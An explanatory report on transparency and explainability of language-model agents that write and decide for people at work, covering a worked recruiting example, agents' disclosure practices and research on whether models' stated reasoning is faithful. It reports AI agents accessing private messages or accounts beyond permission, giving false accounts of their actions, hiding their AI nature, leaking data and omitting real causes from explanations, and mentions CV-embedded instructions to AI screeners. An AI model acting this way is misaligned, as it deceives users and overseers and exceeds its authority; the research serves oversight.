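# Transparency and explainability when language-model agents write and decide for people at work

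## What happens when an agent writes and decides for someone?

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) plans steps, uses tools such as email or databases, and acts for someone with limited supervision. Organisations use agents to draft and send messages, screen job applicants, answer patients and carry out multi-step office tasks. Transparency means being able to find out that an agent acted, what it did and why. Explainability, which is part of transparency, is the ability to give people reasons for an agent's conduct that they can understand and use. Researchers worked on both problems long before these agents existed. Agents make them harder because people must explain a chain of actions across several systems, and because the person affected often never chose to deal with an agent.

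Two current surveys measure how widely US workers use AI, though both cover AI in general and not agents alone. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in their work as of August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, a fifth reported that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits.

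### How an agent works

The first version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. The framework, which IMDA, a Singapore government agency, addresses to organisations that deploy agents, divides a typical agent into parts. The model is the central part and does the planning. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, for example to search a database or send an email. The agent is all of these parts together. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) stress that the language model is the agent's reasoning engine, not the agent itself.

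In use, the parts form a loop. Someone gives the agent a goal. The model writes a plan, calls a tool, takes in the result, revises the plan and calls the next tool, until the task is done or the agent stops to ask. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, put the loop into two short expressions:

aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, meaning its working memory and whatever it has retrieved so far. The action aₜ might be a search or an email, and oₜ is the observation that comes back. The rule π determines how the agent chooses an action in each state. The sign ∼ means that the agent draws its action from a range of possible ones, each with some probability, so it may act differently even in the same state. Each action also depends on all the earlier steps, because they have shaped the current state.

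How much an agent can do depends on its tools, including whether they let it write to a system or only read from it. How much it does unsupervised is a separate matter, and IMDA describes four arrangements. In the tightest, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps. In the third, the agent works alone and needs approval only at critical points. In the loosest, a person observes the agent and may audit its work later.

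### One rejection, step by step

Suppose a company wants to hire a payroll manager. A recruiter gives an agent the job description, access to the applications and an email account. The agent reads and ranks the applications, emails rejections and answers applicants who write back to ask why. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) calls this an "action-capable" recruiting agent, meaning one that keeps track of a case, adapts its next step to what it finds and can also send messages that matter to people. This case is invented, but products already on the market do part of this work. According to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant turns job descriptions and a hiring manager's notes into qualifications and uses them to build a list of candidates. LinkedIn's own figures, reported in HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first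 agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025), put early use at more than 500 companies and 8,000 people. These users reviewed 62% fewer profiles, which saves recruiters time but also means that people see fewer of the candidates' profiles.

The agent in the example first turns the recruiter's notes into criteria. The recruiter asked for five years of payroll work and noted that German would be useful, but the agent made German a requirement. Zhao and Wei, who work through a fictional search of their own, list this silent change from a preference to a hard exclusion as the typical failure of the first step.

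Next the agent extracts facts from 180 CVs. One applicant has six years of payroll experience, but her CV sets out her jobs in two columns and the extraction loses the dates. The field for payroll experience stays empty, and the agent treats the gap as a lack of experience. Zhao and Wei argue that missing evidence should remain "unknown" until someone supplies it. Here it has become a fact about her. (The file need not even be passive material. Applicants can plant instructions to AI screeners in their CVs, as *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out, and then the text under assessment may steer the assessment.)

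Two entries now count against the applicant, no German and no dated payroll work, though no person decided that either should rule her out. The agent ranks her 94th. Later steps cannot correct this, because each works only on what earlier steps pass along. While ranking, the model may have written a reasoning trace, the text a model produces on its way to an answer, that included a phrase such as "limited payroll background". The trace would not show that her payroll background was in the file all along.

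The recruiter then receives a summary with ten names, a paragraph on each, and a line saying that 170 others fell short of the requirements. The recruiter approves it. Zhao and Wei call this risk "decorative approval". In their example, an authorised reviewer must see the pool, the filters, the evidence and the uncertainty before any message goes out, and this recruiter has seen none of those. *Can AI Judge You?* argues that even where recruiters keep formal authority, the screening system influences which applications get attention and how candidates come across before a person looks at them.

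One click approves and sends 170 emails. The applicant's copy thanks her and says that other candidates matched the role more closely. IMDA classes sending communications as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, and recommends human approval before any of them. The company has, in a sense, followed that recommendation, but the applicant sees only the email, which gives no hint of the lost dates.

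The system has kept a log, or execution trace, which records the agent's steps, including the tools it called, the data it read and the messages it sent. The log shows when the agent opened her file, ranked her and sent the email, but it doesn't record the reasons for these actions. An engineer who already suspected a fault in the extraction could compare the original CV with the extracted fields, if the log kept both, but nobody suspects a fault.

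The applicant writes back to ask why. The agent replies with a self-explanation, which is an account of its own decision that a model gives to a person. If the reasoning trace from the ranking is no longer in the agent's memory, the model composes a new reason from the ranking and the extracted fields. The agent tells her that other candidates had more experience in payroll. This answer is courteous and specific but wrong, although nobody meant to deceive her. The recruiter cannot correct it because the summary never mentioned the applicant, and the applicant cannot challenge it effectively because she does not know what information the agent had.

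### Who needs to know what

The recruiter in this story is the user, the person the agent acts for. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The applicant is both a recipient, someone who receives what the agent writes, and an affected person, someone about whom the agent decides or helps to decide. A person can also have only one of these roles. A former manager whom the agent asks for a reference would be just a recipient. If the agent ranked an applicant but never wrote to her, she would be an affected person but not a recipient, and might never learn that there was anything to ask about.

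People in these positions ask some mix of five questions: is this an AI, whose is it, what did it do, why did it do that, and who is accountable for it? Raza and colleagues have a shorter list for someone who faces an agent's recommendation: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? That list suits the recruiter, who knows that an agent is at work. The applicant first needs to know whether an AI was involved, and she can learn this only through disclosure, which means telling a recipient or affected person that AI was used. Whether she is told depends on the product and the employer.

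| Party | What reaches them in the example | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| User (the recruiter) | Ten names and a summary | Whether good applicants dropped out, and at which step |
| Deployer (the company) | The execution trace | Whether the agent kept to its instructions and to the law, with evidence that an outsider could check |
| Recipient (anyone the agent emails) | The email | Whether a person or an agent wrote it, and on whose behalf |
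| Affected person (everyone the agent ranks) | Sometimes an email, sometimes nothing | What counted against them, whether it was true, and who can look at it again |

Different readers need different documents. Raza and colleagues argue that a single record should yield several views: a plain-language account and a route of appeal for users, full traces for developers, and reproducible, signed evidence for auditors. For affected third parties, they propose mainly aggregate information about how the system behaves and accessible means of redress. Aggregate information, such as a report that the agent treats most groups of applicants alike, would do little for the payroll applicant, because her problem is one blank field in one file. She needs the individual account as much as the recruiter does, and its accuracy matters more to her.

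IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents decide. Accountability is hard to assign, though, because several firms each control part of what an agent does. One company may have made the model, another the recruiting platform, and a third the tool that lost the dates, while the recruiter wrote the note about German. IMDA's description of this chain runs from model developers to the end users who interact with the agent, and leaves out people whom the agent only ranks. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes a "responsibility explanation" that would help the candidate by telling her who is accountable at each stage and whom to contact for a human review. This is probably the easiest of the five answers to give, since it requires no insight into the model.

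### Why older explanation methods fit badly

Interpretability and faithfulness are easy to confuse with explainability. Interpretability is insight into a model's internal workings, and it serves mainly researchers and developers. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. The agent's reply to the applicant would do well on a test of whether people can understand and use it, but it has poor faithfulness because it cites a comparison of careers when the actual cause was a lost date. A researcher might trace how the blank field changed numbers inside the model and still have no explanation to send the applicant.

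People in the field use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues note that many writers use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. Raza and colleagues treat transparency as a broader term that covers both, whereas *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system and "explainable and interpretable" as another. A company that calls its agent transparent could therefore be claiming a lot or fairly little.

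Most established explanation methods were developed when a model took one input and returned one output. A credit model, for example, takes in an income, a debt and a payment history and returns a score. Methods such as SHAP and LIME then assign each of these inputs a number for its influence on the score. With the recruiting agent, such a method would have to work on one step at a time. For the ranking step, it might well show that the blank payroll field did most to lower the applicant's position. That would be correct but nearly useless, because the blank came from an earlier step that the method did not cover.

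In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining an agent requires looking at its trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and asking why it took a particular action at a particular point, given the alternatives open to it. They also tested two older explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. On an ordinary classification task, these ranked the inputs consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical order. On two agent benchmarks, one of which uses airline customer-service tasks, they could identify broad traits associated with success over many runs, such as correct use of tools, but could not reliably find which rule a particular failed run had broken.

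Checking the execution traces against a list of behavioural rules did locate the breakdowns. For instance, failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to involve an agent losing track of its own state. A language model did the checking, so the figure depends on how accurately the model checks traces. The contrast between averages and single runs matters more here, because an applicant who asks why they got a decision is asking about a single run.

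Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Systems*, draw a similar conclusion and call for explanations of the whole system, including which tools it used, how it used them and how the results affected its behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues consider reasoning traces necessary but insufficient for this, because a model's account of its own behaviour can differ from what drove that behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action and showing where the two disagree.

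### Three concerns

Hidden reasons are the concern closest to the payroll example. An agent may act for reasons that neither the person affected nor the organisation that deployed it can reconstruct. Mistakes then go uncorrected, and people who want to contest a decision have no definite reasons to challenge.

People may also lose trust in a person or employer who uses agents for sensitive matters. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, the willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. An applicant who discovers that no one read her file may also lose trust in the employer, even if the decision was sound.

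Finally, agents may replace human contact that people value or need. An applicant's reply to a rejection used to have some chance of reaching a recruiter who could reconsider the application or at least be kind. If an agent answers instead, the applicant may hear back within a minute but never reach a person.

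## What do agents now in use reveal to users and recipients?

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025, to find out what developers disclose about them. Twelve of the agents were chat applications with tools, five operated a web browser for the user, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

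### What developers document

The Index used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demos. It included opening accounts to look at the interfaces where possible, but not testing how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 stayed empty. The gaps were most common in the fields on safety and on how agents deal with outside parties, which include much of what a recipient would want to know.

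Users are somewhat better informed. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public material whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve products offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Usage monitoring seems to mean counting how much the agent has run, so a product without it could still show every step.

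Products also differ in how easily users can intervene. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. But once users have given a task to Browser Use's agent or Perplexity's Comet, both of which operate a browser, they cannot easily step in before it finishes. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but agents triggered by a change in the data can work in the background without approval.

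The main figure for recipients is that 21 of the 30 products have no documented default for telling people they are dealing with AI. In the heading for this finding, Staufer and colleagues state that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, which is a stronger claim than the count supports. Their coding separates "None found" (no public information) from "None" (confirmed absence). A developer may have built in a disclosure without documenting it, and a documented disclosure may fail to appear. Having each product write to a test account could settle much of this with little effort. The Index also excludes agents built for a single field, so it would not cover a product that only screens job applicants.

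Business platforms generally leave it to the company that deploys an agent to tell people about it. The manual for HelloRep, an AI messaging product, describes a checkbox that controls whether email replies disclose that AI wrote them, and a menu for choosing the employee whose name and signature the replies will carry. If the box is unticked, a customer may get an AI-written email signed with the name of an employee who has never seen it, with no disclosure that AI wrote it.

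Conduit's *AI disclosure* describes an AI-disclosure sign-off that is off by default and that the business can turn on. When on, it appears only on the first message in a run of AI replies. A customer's reply does not start a new run, so someone who writes back five times may see the sign-off only once, at the top of the thread. It never appears on replies that an employee sends with AI help. Businesses may have a reason to leave such settings off, because people may trust a message less once they learn that AI wrote it, but the law in some places restricts that choice.

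### Personal and workplace agents in late 2026

The Index predates the personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026. Meta's Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved, as Schenck reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). OpenAI's Dots are always on, and each has its own computer and access to the apps the user connects. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can choose what a Dot may do alone, review its work and pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

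Such controls help only if users know what the agent is doing, and the agent's own account may be unreliable. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse browsed a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing.

All of this concerns the user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes Dots as "an extension of you", which is an attractive idea for the user. Someone who receives an email has more reason to want to know which parts came from the user and which came from the agent.

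Separate email addresses for agents make that a little clearer. In December 2026 OpenAI began giving Dots their own addresses, which end in dotmail.com for personal accounts. A user can forward a message to the Dot or copy it into a thread, and it replies from that address. Muse and a rival agent, Grok Bot, already had their own addresses, and Microsoft can set them up for some work agents in Microsoft 365 (Quintet, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots Just Got Their Own Email Addresses*).

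Dedicated email addresses for agents are promoted mostly as a way to protect the user's privacy. Users can pass on particular messages without handing over the whole inbox (Bell, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, 2026). Recipients benefit as a side effect, because anyone who recognises the domain can tell that an agent sent the reply. But a recipient who has never heard of Dotmail may take it for an ordinary mail provider, and neither Quintet nor Sharma, in *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses* (2026), mentions a label in the message itself.

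The recipient also cannot tell whether the owner has read the message. Sharma writes that a Dot may send a reply without asking its owner first if automated checks confirm that the response and its recipients match the original email. Owners who want to see the text beforehand have to ask for a draft. Sending replies this way falls short of the human approval that IMDA recommends.

Recipients may be more surprised by what happens to their replies. Only the owner can instruct a Dot by email, and Quintet explains that the agent cannot act on other people's replies, so the owner has to forward any new information by hand. This presumably stops strangers from steering the agent, but someone who writes back to correct a mistake may get no result and no indication why.

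Workplace agents follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team can share in ChatGPT or add to channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The team decides which data and tools the agent can use and when it needs approval, such as before sending an email. A dashboard shows total runs, the number of users and recent activity, but this information would not explain an individual rejection.

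### Agents that wrote to strangers, or to the wrong people

On 8 September 2026 the developer Jonas Kgomo received an email about Caveat, Kgomo's self-hosted publishing tool. The sender, "Christopher", named several competing products, argued that Caveat had picked the wrong rival, and offered to write a short memo on the subject for a fee. The sender identified itself as an AI in the text, and a line at the bottom repeated that the email came from an AI agent on iLands. Agents on that platform can have email addresses and contact people if their permissions allow it.

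Kgomo knew that the email's sender was an AI and which platform it came from. But as Kgomo explains in *When the Senders Are Machines*, the email did not show whether a person had decided to make the approach or had reviewed the wording, or who would take responsibility if Kgomo answered. A single tailored message also does not show how many others have gone out.

The founder of DB Pro, a software product, had published two similar emails on 31 August, after posting on the forum Hacker News. In one, an agent called Razzlo, also on iLands, offered competitor research for $20 within 48 hours. The other, on behalf of something called Organ, used a public comment about a discount to start a sales pitch. Both emails disclosed that they came from AI.

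A fourth email, dated 2 September, came to the philosopher Toby Ord from "Sam Ellis", who claimed to be an AI agent and journalist. Ellis asked about agents that contact researchers for help or money, and said that a human operator reviews publication decisions. Kgomo points out that someone who reviews publication decisions may not have approved contacting Ord. Ord could not have told from the email whether the operator existed.

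All four senders disclosed that they were AI, while 21 products in the Index have no documented default for disclosure. These four cases can't show how often agents disclose what they are, because the emails attracted notice for carrying the label. Recipients would take unlabelled emails from agents for ordinary sales pitches, so nobody collects them.

In October 2026, Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, in the company's Slack after agents had shared one cloud computer, as Ancell reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026). Mac's colleagues could see the figures, but a Slack post would not ordinarily show them where an agent had got the figures or whether the owner had meant to share them. Mac needed to know that the agents shared a computer, and a request to approve a single message would probably not have mentioned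 it.

Meta's tests of phone calls raised the opposite doubt, that the supposed agent might be a person. Muse can call a business for its user, for example to book a table, and then gives the user a transcript and a summary. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes internal posts showing that Meta had added trained people to place some of the calls. According to one employee, a tester learned this only afterwards and was worried about information shared on the assumption that only an AI would handle it. Even a complete transcript could leave the user wrong about who had spoken. It is not clear how often people made the calls.

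Some of the people involved receive no message from the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes the concern that Muse's memory may take in details about its users' friends, relatives and contacts. If the agent later acts on those details, these people are affected people in the sense used here, but they have no screen on which to see what it is doing.

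### Ways to show that an agent is acting

Developers and researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that an agent could carry. They prove rather different things.

| Evidence | Who can check it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| A label in the message | Any reader | Whoever controlled the message chose to call it AI-written |
| An agent identifier | Usually a website | Which agent the sender claims to be, and more only if something hard to copy backs the claim |
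| A signed web request | A website | The holder of a particular key signed certain parts of the request, and nobody has changed them since |
| A record of what the user authorised | The organisation that receives the request | The user allowed this kind of action, within stated limits |

Labels are the only one of these that an ordinary email reader can use without help. They are also the easiest to add falsely or leave out, as HelloRep's checkbox shows.

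The most common identifier on the web is the user-agent string, a short text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website. Seven of the 30 products in the Index publish stable strings and the ranges of internet addresses their agents connect from. Any program can copy a string, and although an address range is harder to fake, it may cover all of an operator's customers. Six products instead use strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, so that their traffic looks human.

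One reason for agents to hide what they are is that websites may block visitors they recognise as agents. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant that fetches content for a user works like a human assistant and need not obey a site's rules for automated crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the problem for websites, which cannot verify or control agents' access. Perplexity's argument may be a decent one for letting agents in, but it is a weaker one for hiding them, because a shop can ask a human assistant who they work for.

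A signed request gives the website more reliable evidence to check. Among the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found only one that signed its requests, ChatGPT Agent. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9421. HTTP is the protocol browsers and other programs use to request pages from websites and send them forms. By August 2026, some cloud agents were signing requests, according to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior leaders.

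Suppose the payroll applicant has an agent of her own, which submits an application form on another employer's website. The company that runs the agent has made a pair of keys in advance. It keeps the private key, sk, secret and publishes the public key, pk. The agent's software picks the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the method (here POST, which submits data), the name of the website and the path to the page. It writes each part on its own line in a fixed format. A last line lists the covered parts, along with details such as the time of signing, an expiry time and the name of the key. This block of text is the signature base, B. The software then computes the signature:

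σ = Sign(sk, B)

It sends the request with two extra headers. Signature-Input contains the list of covered parts and the other details from the last line, and Signature contains σ. The website looks up the public key, rebuilds the block of text from the request that reached it, which gives B′, and runs a check:

Verify(pk, B′, σ)

The check succeeds only if B′ is identical to B and σ came from the matching private key. If someone had redirected the form to a different page on the way, B′ would differ from B and the check would fail.

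The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers, and it covers the form's contents only if the signer included a digest, a short fingerprint computed from them. Someone who copies the whole signed request may also be able to reuse it before it expires, unless the website rejects repeats. The signing key belongs to the company that runs the agent, so the employer learns which company's agent filled in the form but not whether the applicant asked it to. Emails don't carry these signatures, because they travel between mail servers by another protocol, SMTP.

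The checks that Loosemore calls "Know Your Agent" include a permission from the user, which states what the agent may do, how much and until when. The agent presents this permission to the organisation it deals with. On each consequential request, the organisation checks the operator's signature, then checks that the permission covers this exact action and is still valid. It then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user before anything irreversible. If the request passes, the organisation acts on it and issues a receipt, which lets the user see, stop and challenge what the agent did. If not, it refuses and gives a reason.

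The applicant's permission might allow her agent to apply for payroll jobs until the end of the month. The employer would learn more from that than from a signature, but not whether she wanted this particular job. An agent under someone else's control could also do damage within the limits she had set. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a sign that the approach can work, but does not know whether it will work for benefits, health or housing.

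Kgomo similarly proposes that an agent emailing a stranger should provide verifiable information about whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it. Christopher's email had a name and a label, which Kgomo considers only a start.

### When the agent uses its owner's account

All of these methods require someone to add something to the message or request, but an agent working in its user's ordinary account need not add anything. Loosemore explains that if the agent operates the user's own browser or phone, the website may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the user.

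When an agent sends an email from a user's own account, the email also goes out under the user's name and address, just as if the user had typed it. Gemini in Gmail and Claude's Gmail connection use the user's existing inbox, as Quintet notes, and OpenAI's Outlook connection for ChatGPT searches the signed-in user's mailbox.

Organisations can sometimes detect these agents anyway. According to Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026), the news site Axios reported in October 2026 that major US banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents attempted actions that seemed independent of the customer's instructions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also covered the discovery. A bank can watch a whole session for signs of automation, which someone reading a single email cannot do. But these signs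 only suggest that software is operating the account, and don't establish what the customer allowed it to do.

Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. Spending caps, fresh confirmations and ways to undo a transaction protect the customer whether or not anyone detects the agent. These measures would do little for the payroll applicant, who has no transaction to confirm or reverse. If the recruiter's agent writes to her from the recruiter's own account, she will probably learn that an agent wrote the message only if the recruiter or the company tells her.

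## Does an agent's stated reasoning show why it acted?

When the payroll applicant asks why the agent rejected her, the answer could draw on the agent's reasoning trace or be a new explanation written in response to her question. Either would probably sound sensible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call this quality plausibility in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). They argue that models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible but may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect how the model reached the decision. A true account and an invented one can use the same words, so researchers can't tell them apart just by reading more closely. They have to change something and see how the model responds.

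### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher puts a multiple-choice question to a model and notes the answer. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint that points to another option, such as a line saying that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely caused the switch. The researcher then looks for any mention of the hint in the trace, and the result is a simple fraction:

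faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models followed cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short the written reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes and reworded sentences, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the altered text. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task.

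In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test, with six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which write long traces before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and apparent care are not evidence that a trace is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness score for a model hides large differences. Models mentioned hints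 that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with someone 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Young's most important finding for the payroll applicant is that the models acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list every influence. Either way, a reader who gets only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

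These percentages depend on a judgement, usually made by another model, about whether a trace really acknowledges a hint. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of making that judgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the hints that invited agreement, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance. Differences in how the traces were judged may explain part of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 results.

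### Predicting the next decision

Hint tests also depend on hints changing a model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints stop working as models improve, which leaves little to measure. Young's hints still changed the answer in about a quarter of all runs, so hint tests are still usable on open-weight models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues base their own test on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

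In one of the datasets, the task is to predict whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon. Suppose a model predicts that a junior researcher on a low salary will leave, and explains that her pay decided it. An observer sees her profile and the model's answer, and then a second profile that differs in one or two features, say a higher salary and a longer commute. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The observer might guess "leave" again without the explanation but would guess "stay" after reading it. The model then gives its own answer for the second profile, which shows whether the explanation helped the observer predict it.

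Mayne and colleagues turn this into a score, the normalised simulatability gain. Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them. Then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG divides the improvement in the observer's accuracy by the largest improvement possible. An observer who is already right 90% of the time, for example, can gain at most ten percentage points. Suppose an observer predicts the model correctly on 700 of 1,000 pairs of profiles without the explanations and on 790 with them. Errors fall from 300 to 210, so NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative score would mean that they made the observer's predictions worse overall.

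The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Five language models served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%, and raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations also helped when the observers read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

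The best explanations removed roughly a third of the observers' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random cannot be fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, an ideal observer could have removed 77.8% of the errors. The model's explanations removed 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the errors that remained.

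The scores also varied by subject, from 42.8% on a diabetes dataset to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. The paper describes one of these dilemmas as an example of a badly misleading explanation. A car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle cannot explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

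Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest model they list and in about 6% to 9% for models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In a task about predicting people's income, these failures were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty putting complicated criteria into words rather than an attempt to hide bias. That is somewhat reassuring about deliberate concealment, but less reassuring for hiring, because education and occupation are most of what a hiring agent has to weigh.

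All the main tests used tables of facts and yes-or-no answers. Mayne and colleagues leave extending the score to free text as an open question, and they warn that an average score may not give enough assurance where a single failure matters.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Other researchers look inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked at what point in a trace the model had in effect settled on its answer. They used three methods and compared them at each point:

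- A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict the model's final answer from the numerical activity inside it.
- Forced answering, in which the researchers cut the trace off and make the model answer at once.
- A second language model, which reads the trace so far and reports whether the text has reached an answer.

If the probe can predict the final answer long before a reader of the text could, the model is writing out deliberation about a question it has already settled. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, and they found a lot of it on easier questions that mostly require recall. They measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader gained accuracy along the trace, so zero means that both improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easier questions but only 0.012 on graduate-level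 science questions, where its written reasoning closely tracked its internal state. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was partly performative even on the hard questions.

Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the hard ones, at similar accuracy. Not all of the remaining text was padding, though. Backtracking and announcements of a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so visible doubt in a trace does seem to be informative.

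Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal state already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches they counted, the answer had already settled but the model kept writing text that looked like deliberation. Replacing that text with other text barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, so the model had not been using it.

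The two studies disagree about where written reasoning is most trustworthy. Boppana and colleagues found that it matched the model's actual reasoning most closely on hard questions, where the model needed to write in order to get the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the match tended to be worse where writing helped accuracy most. The second study used different problems, mostly smaller models and a different measure, any of which could explain the conflict. It is therefore not yet safe to assume that a model's written reasoning is real because the task was hard.

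None of these studies examined an agent ranking CVs. But comparing a blank field with a five-year requirement seems closer to recalling a fact than to solving a graduate physics problem, so the recruiting agent may well have settled on a low ranking for the applicant before it wrote anything about her.

### Can a model report on itself?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's explanation of its own answer can be introspection. They argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision the model makes. And a model inclined to agree with people may give whatever justification the reader seems to expect.

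Mayne and colleagues have some evidence against the first of these points. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If explanations were only plausible commentary, the swap should have made no difference. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of that advantage could come from a model having access to its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no trace, had an advantage too.

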